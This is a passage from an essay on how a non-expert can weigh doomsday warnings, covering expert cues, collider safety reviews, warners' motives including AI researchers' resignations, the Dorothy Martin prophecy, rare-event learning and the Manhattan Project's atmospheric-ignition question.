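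**One cue is a stated mechanism that specialists can check.** MIT News reports Clarke as saying that people with sound warnings hand their data to other experts and say "prove me wrong". His evidence comes from chosen examples, but there is also a logical reason to look for a mechanism. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider whether dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can name a plausible way for this to happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the fear gives no reason to do either. Goldman suggests that a layperson who can't check a mechanism can still notice whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. He warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating.

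**Agreement or division among specialists.** Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement counts as further evidence only if that expert would be less likely to agree when the claim is false than when it is true. Suppose the first expert's support has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the second would agree 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the combined ratio is still 4. If the second would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, the ratio rises to 6. A thousand disciples who would repeat their teacher's claim whether or not it was true therefore add no evidence for it. This argument doesn't depend on chosen examples, but it doesn't establish how independent the experts in a given field are. Relying on agreement can also mean missing a real danger, because the first person to notice it may be the only one warning of it.

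**Earlier predictions from the same model that came true.** Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Few people could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. The successes have to come from the same model, though. James Hansen, who won the bet on temperatures, told Congress in 1988 that human activity was warming the planet, and later warming supported his claim. He has since warned that the sea could rise by several metres in as little as 50 years. His record is good evidence that he understands warming but weaker evidence that he knows how fast ice sheets collapse. Successes also mean little without a count of failures, because, as a reader of Clarke's article replied, anyone who forecast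 a slump for every major city would be right about a few.

The cue with the least evidence behind it is whether a warner accepts a date or result that would refute the claim. Miller's followers and Mhlakela both set dates, then chose new ones when the first passed, so naming a date does little to separate sound warners from unsound ones. How a warner responds to a failed prediction is more revealing, but someone hearing the first warning can't know that yet.

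### The collider that might have swallowed the Earth

Physicists have answered at least one doomsday claim in detail instead of dismissing it. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes atomic nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) says that a man named Wagner wrote to a science magazine suggesting that the machine might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible.

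Another fear was about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth had become strange matter. When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), critics worried mainly about black holes and sought an injunction against it.

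The main defence was that similar collisions had already happened in nature without causing a disaster. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars with more energy than any collider can produce. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argued from the Moon's survival over billions of years, and from theory, that RHIC would not create dangerous strangelets. For the LHC, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy had struck the Earth since it formed, about a hundred thousand times the number of collisions planned for the LHC.

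A serious objection to this defence was that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by the LHC's head-on collisions could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth or the Sun whatever their speed, and that neutral ones would stop inside very dense stars, which have survived. They also expected any tiny black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed this radiation directly, but the argument from dense stars doesn't depend on it.

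Ord and colleagues accepted that these reviews were thorough, but pointed out that a safety argument can itself be wrong. The probability of disaster has two parts:

*P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)*

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if the argument is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

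Physicists have made such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The RHIC safety case also wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that we could only find ourselves on a planet that had survived. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. Their corrected calculation still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

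For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low. Using the starting probability of 1/202 from the record of failed doomsday claims instead gives about 3,200 expected deaths, more than three times the limit. But that record is invented and mixes many kinds of claims, so this calculation can't show that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

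The argument is more convincing against extremely small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A calculation may give such a number, but nobody can be that sure the calculation is right. The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't rely on the first. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. The LHC began colliding protons in 2009, and none of the feared disasters has followed.

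### A three-question tree for doomsday claims

The first three cues can form a tree that picks out claims for a full inquiry:

1. Does the warner state a mechanism that specialists can check? If not, set the claim aside.
2. If so, have independent specialists examined the claim and largely rejected it? If they haven't, or are divided, give it a full inquiry.
3. If they have rejected it, have earlier predictions from the same model come true? If so, give it a full inquiry, and otherwise set it aside.

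The first question removes prophecies and anonymous posts with little effort, along with some warnings about real dangers that people have noticed but can't yet explain. The second treats the lack of any verdict as a reason to look, so it doesn't penalise the first person to notice a danger. The third gives a lone dissenter with a good record another chance. Setting a claim aside means spending no more time on it for now, not declaring it false.

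Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer passes the first question because they described how chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. In 1974 the claim was new and specialists had not rejected it, so under the second question it warrants a full inquiry.

The collider fears show why the date matters. The strangelet claim described a mechanism, and in 1999 no panel had yet reviewed the danger at RHIC, so the tree leads to an inquiry. By 2008 physicists had examined and rejected the claim that the LHC could create dangerous black holes, and Ord and colleagues found no theoretical paper that treated such black holes as a hazard. The critics also had no record of successful predictions, and RHIC had run for years without harm. At that point, the tree leads to setting the claim aside after three questions. Both examples illustrate how to use the tree but don't test it, because the outcomes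 were already known when the questions were chosen.

Nobody has measured the tree's hit and false alarm rates, so these figures are invented. Suppose an agency hears 2,000 claims, of which 10 are real.

| Result | Real dangers | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10 | 1,990 |
| State a checkable mechanism | 9 | 398 |
| Go to inquiry at question 2 | 7 | 98 |
| Go to inquiry at question 3 | 1 | 30 |
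| Total sent to inquiry | 8 | 128 |

The tree selects 80% of the true claims and 6.4% of the false ones, so selection has a likelihood ratio of about 12 and raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.5% to about 6%. The tree still classifies only 93.5% of the claims correctly. Dismissing them all is right about 99.5% of the time, but it misses every true claim.

Suppose each question takes 15 minutes, and a full inquiry takes 100 hours and always establishes whether the claim is true. The agency asks 2,709 questions in all, because most claims leave the tree after the first question. Acting still costs 1,000 and prevents a loss of 100,000, but a full inquiry now costs 200, much more than the quick look in the earlier example.

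| Policy | Real dangers found | Hours of work | Total cost and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every claim | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Use the tree, then inquire | 8 of 10 | About 14,300 | About 237,000 |
| Inquire into every claim | 10 of 10 | 200,000 | 410,000 |

The tree cuts the total by about three-quarters compared with dismissal and takes about eight people a year, but it misses two real dangers. If a full inquiry cost less than about 107, those misses would outweigh the savings, and an agency with enough staff should inquire into every claim instead.

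The result holds even if the tree performs poorly. If it found only one real danger in ten and raised just as many false alarms, it would still prevent a net loss of 99,000 for about 27,000 worth of checking. But its accuracy could fall if warners learned the questions. Anyone can add technical language to a prophecy, so the first question works only if someone with the right training judges whether the warning really describes a mechanism that can be checked.

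## Judging the charge that the warner gains from the alarm

A listener who can't judge the evidence for a warning may still be able to judge the person giving it. Critics often accuse people who make doomsday claims of gaining money, followers or importance from the alarm. Such a gain weakens a warning only to the extent that the warner would have given it even if there were no danger.

### Two warnings about a levee

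Suppose that one old levee in 202 is weak, which matches the starting probability from the 200 failed doomsday claims. An inspector with nothing at stake would call a levee unsafe in 80% of cases where it is weak and 10% of cases where it is sound, so the inspector's warning has a likelihood ratio of 8. Now suppose the warning comes from a firm that sells flood defences. There is a chance *m* that the firm's managers would raise the alarm whatever their engineers found. Otherwise, they report as honestly as the inspector. The likelihood ratio of their warning is:

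*[m + (1 − m) × 0.8] / [m + (1 − m) × 0.1]*

| Chance that the firm would warn regardless (*m*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the levee is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 3.8% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 2.1% |
| 25% | 2.6 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.5% |

Even a 10% suspicion nearly halves the ratio. If protecting the town is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above 1%, residents should still act when *m* is 25%, but not when it is 50%.

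The ratio never falls below 1, however greedy the managers are, so the charge can at most return the residents to their starting probability. The warning would count as evidence of safety only if the managers were more likely to give it when the levee was sound. A company might show this pattern if it boasted about a frightening product only when it knew the product was harmless, because a dangerous one would bring lawsuits. But a critic has to give a reason to expect the pattern, and a profit motive alone is not enough.

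An engineer who works for the levee's owner would lose his job if he gave a warning. Whether that sacrifice makes his warning stronger than the inspector's depends on which warnings the threat of being fired deters.

| Warner | Warns if the levee is weak | Warns if it is sound | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector with nothing at stake | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Firm that would warn regardless half the time | 90% | 55% | 1.6 |
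| Engineer who voices one worry in four | 20% | 2.5% | 8 |
| Engineer who speaks only when almost sure | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |

If fear keeps an engineer from voicing most of his worries, sound and unsound alike, the worries he does voice are no more reliable than the inspector's. He is unlikely to be pretending, because speaking up could lose him his job, but he is still as likely to be sincerely mistaken. His warning is stronger than the inspector's only if that risk makes him check his figures again.

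Motive also affects how much we can learn from silence. The firm stays silent in 10% of cases where the levee is weak and 45% where it is sound, so its silence is fairly good evidence of safety. The engineer who voices one worry in four stays silent in 80% of cases where it is weak and 97.5% where it is sound, so his silence is only weak evidence of safety.

### Why a motive cannot make a claim false

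The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from. A locksmith who tells a customer that her back door doesn't lock may want to sell her a lock, but his motive no longer matters once she has tried the door herself.

A motive matters more when the evidence is data than when it is a single door, because an interested party can choose which measurements to publish. If the locksmith tested twenty doors in the street and mentioned only the three that failed, his results would be true but would mislead the customer about the street. A motive is therefore a good reason to ask for all the results or to have someone else repeat the tests. Regulators had little chance of doing either with leaded petrol, because its makers did almost all the research.

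### Dorothy Martin's flood

Money is only one reason to keep raising an alarm. Someone who has given up a career for a prophecy may need it to be true. If people in doomsday movements go on warning whatever happens, their warnings have a likelihood ratio near 1, even though they are sincere. Many people believe that members of such movements do go on warning whatever happens, largely because of one book.

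In 1954, Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), their book about the group, reports that it mostly avoided publicity before the date. After the saucers failed to come, Martin received a message that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and they telephoned the newspapers with the news. The psychologists concluded that deeply committed believers who have one another's support will respond to a failed prophecy by preaching harder. Festinger made the case a leading example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

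Kelly (2025) read Festinger's papers after researchers gained access to them early that year, and argued in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* that the book's main claims are false and that Festinger and his colleagues knew it. His best evidence comes from the months before the flood was due, when Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently none had printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did so in September 1954 and ran a sequel in October. Martin was also recruiting schoolchildren, and local parents and police objected. If the group was already preaching eagerly, its calls to the newspapers after the flood failed to come were not the change that the theory required.

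Kelly also shows that the psychologists counted similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery-plot salesman who came to the door. The book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of energetic preaching. The psychologists could reply that by then the saucers had already failed to arrive once. But if any failed arrival can mark the start of the surge in preaching, the theory becomes much easier to confirm.

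The observers also influenced the group they were studying. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, they made up a third of it. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When no saucer came, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and said his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer invented messages from aliens for a member of the group.

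The group broke up soon after that night. In 1955, Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Within two years, she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. She attracted new followers under another name, and they later compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the 1954 prophecy. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted, or that they spread the prophecy afterwards.

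Festinger's own accounts are also inconsistent. According to the 1956 book, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan were heavily committed. A year later, he described a group of 25 to 30 who believed completely. Bunk's *It’s One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever* quotes his 1957 statement that the conviction of those who faced the prophecy's failure together "did not seem to waver".

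### Whether failed prophecies strengthen a movement

We can't tell from one group how doomsday movements usually behave, whichever account of it is right. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) therefore reviewed the published cases and found that the most common outcome after a failed prophecy was the end of the group. Scholars had believed the opposite partly because of survivorship bias, since surviving groups are much easier to find and study than disbanded ones. In an influential 1985 review, the scholar of religion Gordon Melton gave five examples of groups that had survived. According to Kelly, two fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can establish what happened to another.

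Groups that based their prophecies on an accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than groups that relied on a leader's visions. This makes sense, because a Christian who loses confidence in a date can blame the calculation and keep the rest of the faith. A group can also survive but decline. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes a Baha'i sect whose members entered fallout shelters on 29 April 1980, expecting a third of humanity to die within an hour. The sect continued through many more failed predictions, but an earlier study by Balch found that the 1980 failure had reduced its numbers, conviction and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates harmed recruitment.

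Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, is not convinced that Kelly has overturned the older view. He told The Debrief that the focus on preaching was "a bit narrow", because Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. He agreed that the study had ethical problems but doubted that they did much damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance.

Martin's retraction supports Gulyas's point. She had sent her followers into the garden to meet a saucer, but later said she had never really expected one. That looks more like revising her memory of what she had believed, which is one way people reduce dissonance, than admitting a mistake. Kelly's evidence is strong against the claim that failure made the group preach harder, but weaker against the claim that its leading members explained the failure away.

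People who have sacrificed for a belief often keep their general outlook by dropping or reinterpreting a failed prediction, and some leaders keep naming new dates. But many followers leave, so it is a mistake to assume that everyone in a doomsday movement is immune to evidence.

### Advertising and regulation

Critics of AI warnings make two versions of the charge of self-interest. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the technology critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products seem more capable and distracts from their ordinary harms. Philip Ball similarly argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story. The other version, made by the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, is that established companies encourage fear to obtain regulations that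 keep out smaller rivals.

The companies do have a motive to advertise. In September 2026, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, put Anthropic's possible valuation at close to $2 trillion and OpenAI's target at more than $1 trillion. Investors might assume that a machine that might end the world could also do almost any job, and they might pay more for shares in the company building it.

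However, the motive of gain explains some statements better than others. An advertiser would want customers to think that the product was powerful and under the company's control. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two researchers who still worked there publicly supported him. As Nolan reports, Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". American courts sometimes admit second-hand testimony about a statement so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. The two researchers' admissions are weaker evidence than such a statement, since both men kept their jobs and a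 critic can say that even an uncontrollable product sounds impressive, but a sales department would not choose to publish them.

Marks added that the more senior the employee, the more worried they are. That fits the view that people become more alarmed as they learn more about the technology. It also fits Marx's view, because senior people usually own more shares. Records that nobody expected to become public, such as private messages and meeting minutes, could help distinguish the two explanations.

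The regulatory charge is plausible because large companies can afford rules that small ones can't. If a licence cost $100 million a year, that would be 0.01% of the value of a trillion-dollar company and twice the value of a start-up worth $50 million. We can test the charge by asking whom a warner's proposed remedy would hurt. A company that asks for expensive licences may be protecting itself. It would have much less to gain from a pause on its own work, unless the pause also kept its rivals from catching up. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's posts by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). If companies were spreading fear to get convenient rules, they were taking a considerable risk of getting rules like these instead.

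Some critics doubt the warners' sincerity because they would expect researchers who truly believed their work could kill everyone to stop doing it. Coxon answered that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but race to get there first because they believe rivals would be less careful. This may be a bad reason, but people who hold it can believe their own warnings and keep building. Wennerberg accepts that the researchers mean what they say, but finds it strange that they discuss extinction so calmly and suspects that they take some pleasure in the drama. Surgeons and air-crash investigators are also calm about death, so a calm tone is very weak evidence of motive.

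### Warners who gave something up

Coxon's case is the best recent test of a warning that cost the warner money. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably kept their shares.

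This is good evidence that Coxon wasn't trying to raise Anthropic's share price, but he may have had other interests. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which might gain value if his warning hurt Anthropic or made all AI seem more powerful, and lose value if it led to a pause. He said that neither company was acting responsibly, which doesn't suggest that he was trying to help OpenAI. He also gained an audience, with more than 100 million views in about a day, and he hopes to work on informing the public about AI. Someone who wanted that career might be willing to lose the shares for it.

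We also need to allow for the number of people who could have resigned. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving with a public warning even if there is no danger. The chance that at least one will do so is over 99%. A single resignation would then be almost no evidence of danger, however much the person gave up. The evidence would be stronger if far more than the expected five people left, or if many who stayed agreed with them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. A few unusually anxious people can't account for that many signatures, though signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

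A sacrifice is evidence that a warner is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Laughead lost his job at a university health centre for promoting Martin's prophecy. On the night the saucers failed to come, he told Riecken that he had given up just about everything and added, "I can't afford to doubt." His losses had made it harder for him to change his mind. A sacrifice made when the warner speaks is therefore better evidence than one made years earlier, because the older sacrifice may now be one of his reasons for continuing to believe.

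Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has spent much of his career trying to build general AI, raises a different objection. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon feared AI before working on it. In 2021, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. A year later, he reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation that supports effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI. Goertzel describes the exact figure as gossip and accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

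If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weaker evidence than it would be from a programmer who was horrified by what he found, because someone who arrived expecting a catastrophe might have left with the same warning whatever he saw. It is still some evidence, since three years inside the two companies could have reassured him and evidently did not. If the same movement trained or paid several warners, their agreement also counts for less, as agreement among one teacher's disciples would.

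Coxon's critics have also questioned his account of how the warning spread. He had said he wasn't working with outside organisations. According to a post that SmokingJoe copied to an online forum (*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, 2026), the news site Pirate Wires then reported, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had booked his interviews. The conservative site RedState repeated the story in Smith's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). If the report is accurate, it is a reason to trust Coxon less when he describes his own conduct, and it would help explain why so many people heard him. But it doesn't affect Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacks a plan, which didn't depend on Coxon's word.

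### The same test for people who dismiss

People who deny a danger can also profit from doing so, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous. A disinterested expert would call the product safe in 20% of cases where it is dangerous and 90% of cases where it is not, so the expert's reassurance lowers the probability to about 2.4%. If there is a 50% chance that the company would call its product safe regardless, and it would otherwise report as the expert does, its reassurance lowers the probability only to about 6.6%. If the company would always call its product safe, the listener should stay at 10%.

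AI companies can profit from both warnings and reassurance. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have denied any inherent conflict between safety and capability, arguing that more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. Someone who dismisses the warnings because the companies are about to sell shares should be equally suspicious of this reassurance. An investor in AI start-ups who complains that fear is being used to obtain regulation also has money at stake, since his companies would have to pay to comply. The same is true of a campaign group that such investors fund to oppose new rules.

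Smaller interests count too, such as Marx's new book and the possibility that stricter rules could obstruct the kind of AI Goertzel wants to build. Neither interest makes their claims false. Among Goertzel's claims about Coxon's past, the one about the scholarship is hard to check because, as he notes, records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. The investors' claim about regulation is easier to check, because one can compare what a proposed rule would cost a large company and a small one.

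## Checking whether a new technology falls outside the record

A long record of false alarms can mislead even a careful listener if the new danger is of a kind that didn't exist while the record was growing. In Gigerenzer's example, a river's good safety record lost most of its value once a crocodile moved in. Someone who hears a warning about a new technology has to work out whether it poses a danger that the record doesn't cover. The warner's word isn't enough, because almost everyone who raises an alarm says the danger is new.

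### Kind and wicked environments

The decision researchers Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer say that inference involves two settings, one where people acquire information and one where they use it. They call a learning environment kind if the two settings match closely and wicked if they don't. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) recommends this idea to other engineers. Hogarth had earlier defined the terms by feedback. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises his definition, in which feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment and biased or missing in a wicked one. A meteorologist works in a kind environment because she forecasts rain and finds out the next day whether she was right.

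The environment is wicked by either definition for someone who dismisses doomsday claims. Each correct dismissal brings feedback when the date passes and nothing happens, but a mistaken one may bring feedback only once. Suppose one warning in 1,000 is true. A person who ignores 50 of them has a 95% chance of coming to no harm, and will probably grow surer of the rule each time. The setting where the person learned the rule may also differ from the one where they apply it, since they learned it from warnings about harvests and oil wells and may now be applying it to a virus.

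### Learning about rare events from experience

Psychologists have measured how people treat rare events when they can rely only on experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for small sums. Half read a description of each gamble, including the probabilities. The others saw two buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to see what each one paid, and then chose one to play for money.

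One of the choices resembles a decision about precautions. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the description, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons. In the second group, 12 students had seen the 32-point loss less often than its probability implied, and all of them gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13.

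Across six choices, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. The button-pressers stopped after a median of 15 draws, and 78% of them had seen the rare outcome less often than expected. Chance alone makes this likely. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, with a 10% chance of an event on each draw, about 392 will see it once or not at all, and 323 will see it at least three times. Recent draws, which seldom include a rare event, also influenced the students more than early ones did.

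The usual gap is smaller. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They found an average gap of 9.7 or 13.4 points, depending on the measure, and about 20 points when one option had a certain outcome, as when people decide whether to pay for protection. Small samples were the main cause. In 36% of the trials in which people decided when to stop sampling, they chose without seeing every possible outcome. But some of the gap remained even when experimenters removed nearly all the sampling error.

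People who read descriptions tend to do the opposite and act as if rare events were more probable than they are. So someone who reads a vivid article about plague may overreact to the same odds that someone who has lived thirty years without one ignores. These gambles were for pennies, and the researchers counted any probability up to 20% as rare, so the gap may be larger or smaller for catastrophes.

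More draws would have corrected most of the button-pressers' errors, because each button's odds stayed the same. More draws would not help someone whose source of evidence had changed.

### When the old process no longer governs

A record bears on a new hazard only if the process that produced the record also governs the hazard. Listeners will often be unsure whether it does. If *w* is the probability that the old process still governs, the probability that the new claim is true is:

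*w × P(true under the old process) + (1 − w) × P(true under a new process)*

In the example of 200 failed claims, the record gives the probability under the old process as 1/202. The probability under a new process has to come from evidence about the hazard itself. The table shows the result for three possible values.

| Chance that the old process still governs (*w*) | If the new process gives 0.1% | If it gives 1% | If it gives 10% |
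|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If precautions are worthwhile when the probability of disaster exceeds 1%, a one-in-ten chance that the past record no longer applies can be enough to justify them, but only if the new process would make disaster fairly likely. If the new process is safer than the old one, the change lowers the probability of disaster. Showing only that a technology is new makes the past record less reassuring, but doesn't give a reason to fear the technology.

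### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do moderate harm, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. People have drawn many balls and no black one, and they can't put a ball back. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball, meaning that at some level of technology, devastation would become extremely likely unless societies greatly improved their policing or international cooperation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

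A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave survivors to record it, so the harmless draws are evidence about the urn, but they are better evidence about the next draw than about a long series. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule to the urn and concludes that past success gives little reason to expect that we will never draw a black ball. Under the rule's assumptions, the chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws, after *n* harmless ones, is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 harmless inventions, that chance is about 0.1% for the next invention and about 50% for the next 1,000 combined. Someone who initially thought black balls were very rare would get much lower figures, and the post acknowledges that the model may be too naive.

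In the model, all draws are also alike. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 past inventions could hurt only people nearby, while ten gave somebody the power to harm millions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of black balls if all 1,000 inventions count, but the limit is 26% if only the ten count.

Which past technologies count as evidence depends on how the harm would come about, and Bostrom describes several ways. A weapon might become so easy to make that a few malicious people could destroy cities. A military technology might give an advantage to whichever state struck first. Millions of people might each do slight damage that adds up, as greenhouse gas emissions do. An experiment might have a hidden flaw. We can learn little about any of these from the safety of steam engines and vaccines. But later inventions can protect people from earlier ones, and Bostrom accepts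 that affordable protection can remove a vulnerability.

### What Rutherford called moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Today in Science History quotes this from the next day's Times. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford was right about the experiments he was discussing, though people usually tell this story to show that experts shouldn't call things impossible.

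Physicists had been firing protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons failed to cause a reaction, and the beam used far more energy than the few successes released. Those results gave no reason to expect a source of power. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no charge and can enter a nucleus easily. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the Times article had briefly mentioned that neutrons might be used.

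Szilard's idea, as the BBC's *A Point of View* explains it, was that a neutron might make an atom release two more neutrons, each of which would hit another atom, doubling the number of reactions at each step. After 81 steps, the total would be about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. The proton experiments were good evidence about protons, but they were no guide to a method that used neutrons instead.

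This was still only a possibility, because Szilard didn't know which element would behave this way. At the end of 1938 two German chemists found that neutrons could split uranium, but Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist, still dismissed the idea of a chain reaction with the word "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of a book warning about AI, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant. Fermi said it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, and Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. Under the cost-loss rule Rabi was right, since a 10% chance of such a weapon easily justified some experiments. In 1939 several teams found that splitting uranium does release extra neutrons, and on 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago produced a chain reaction.

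### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set off fusion in the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question seriously enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. The safety record of ordinary explosives was no help, because an atomic bomb would produce temperatures that no explosive had reached.

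The physicists had another record to use, the study of nuclear reactions in stars. In 1938, Teller and George Gamow had worked out how to calculate the rate of these reactions, and the same physics governs hot nitrogen anywhere. Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely. A fuller report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller survives from 1946, the year after the first test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains its argument. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot gas loses it. The electrons in hot air give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them.

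Where the three physicists were uncertain, they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they touched. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's warning that the ratio of losses to gains fell to only about 1.6. This occurred at around 100 billion degrees, which no bomb then planned could produce. The report still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

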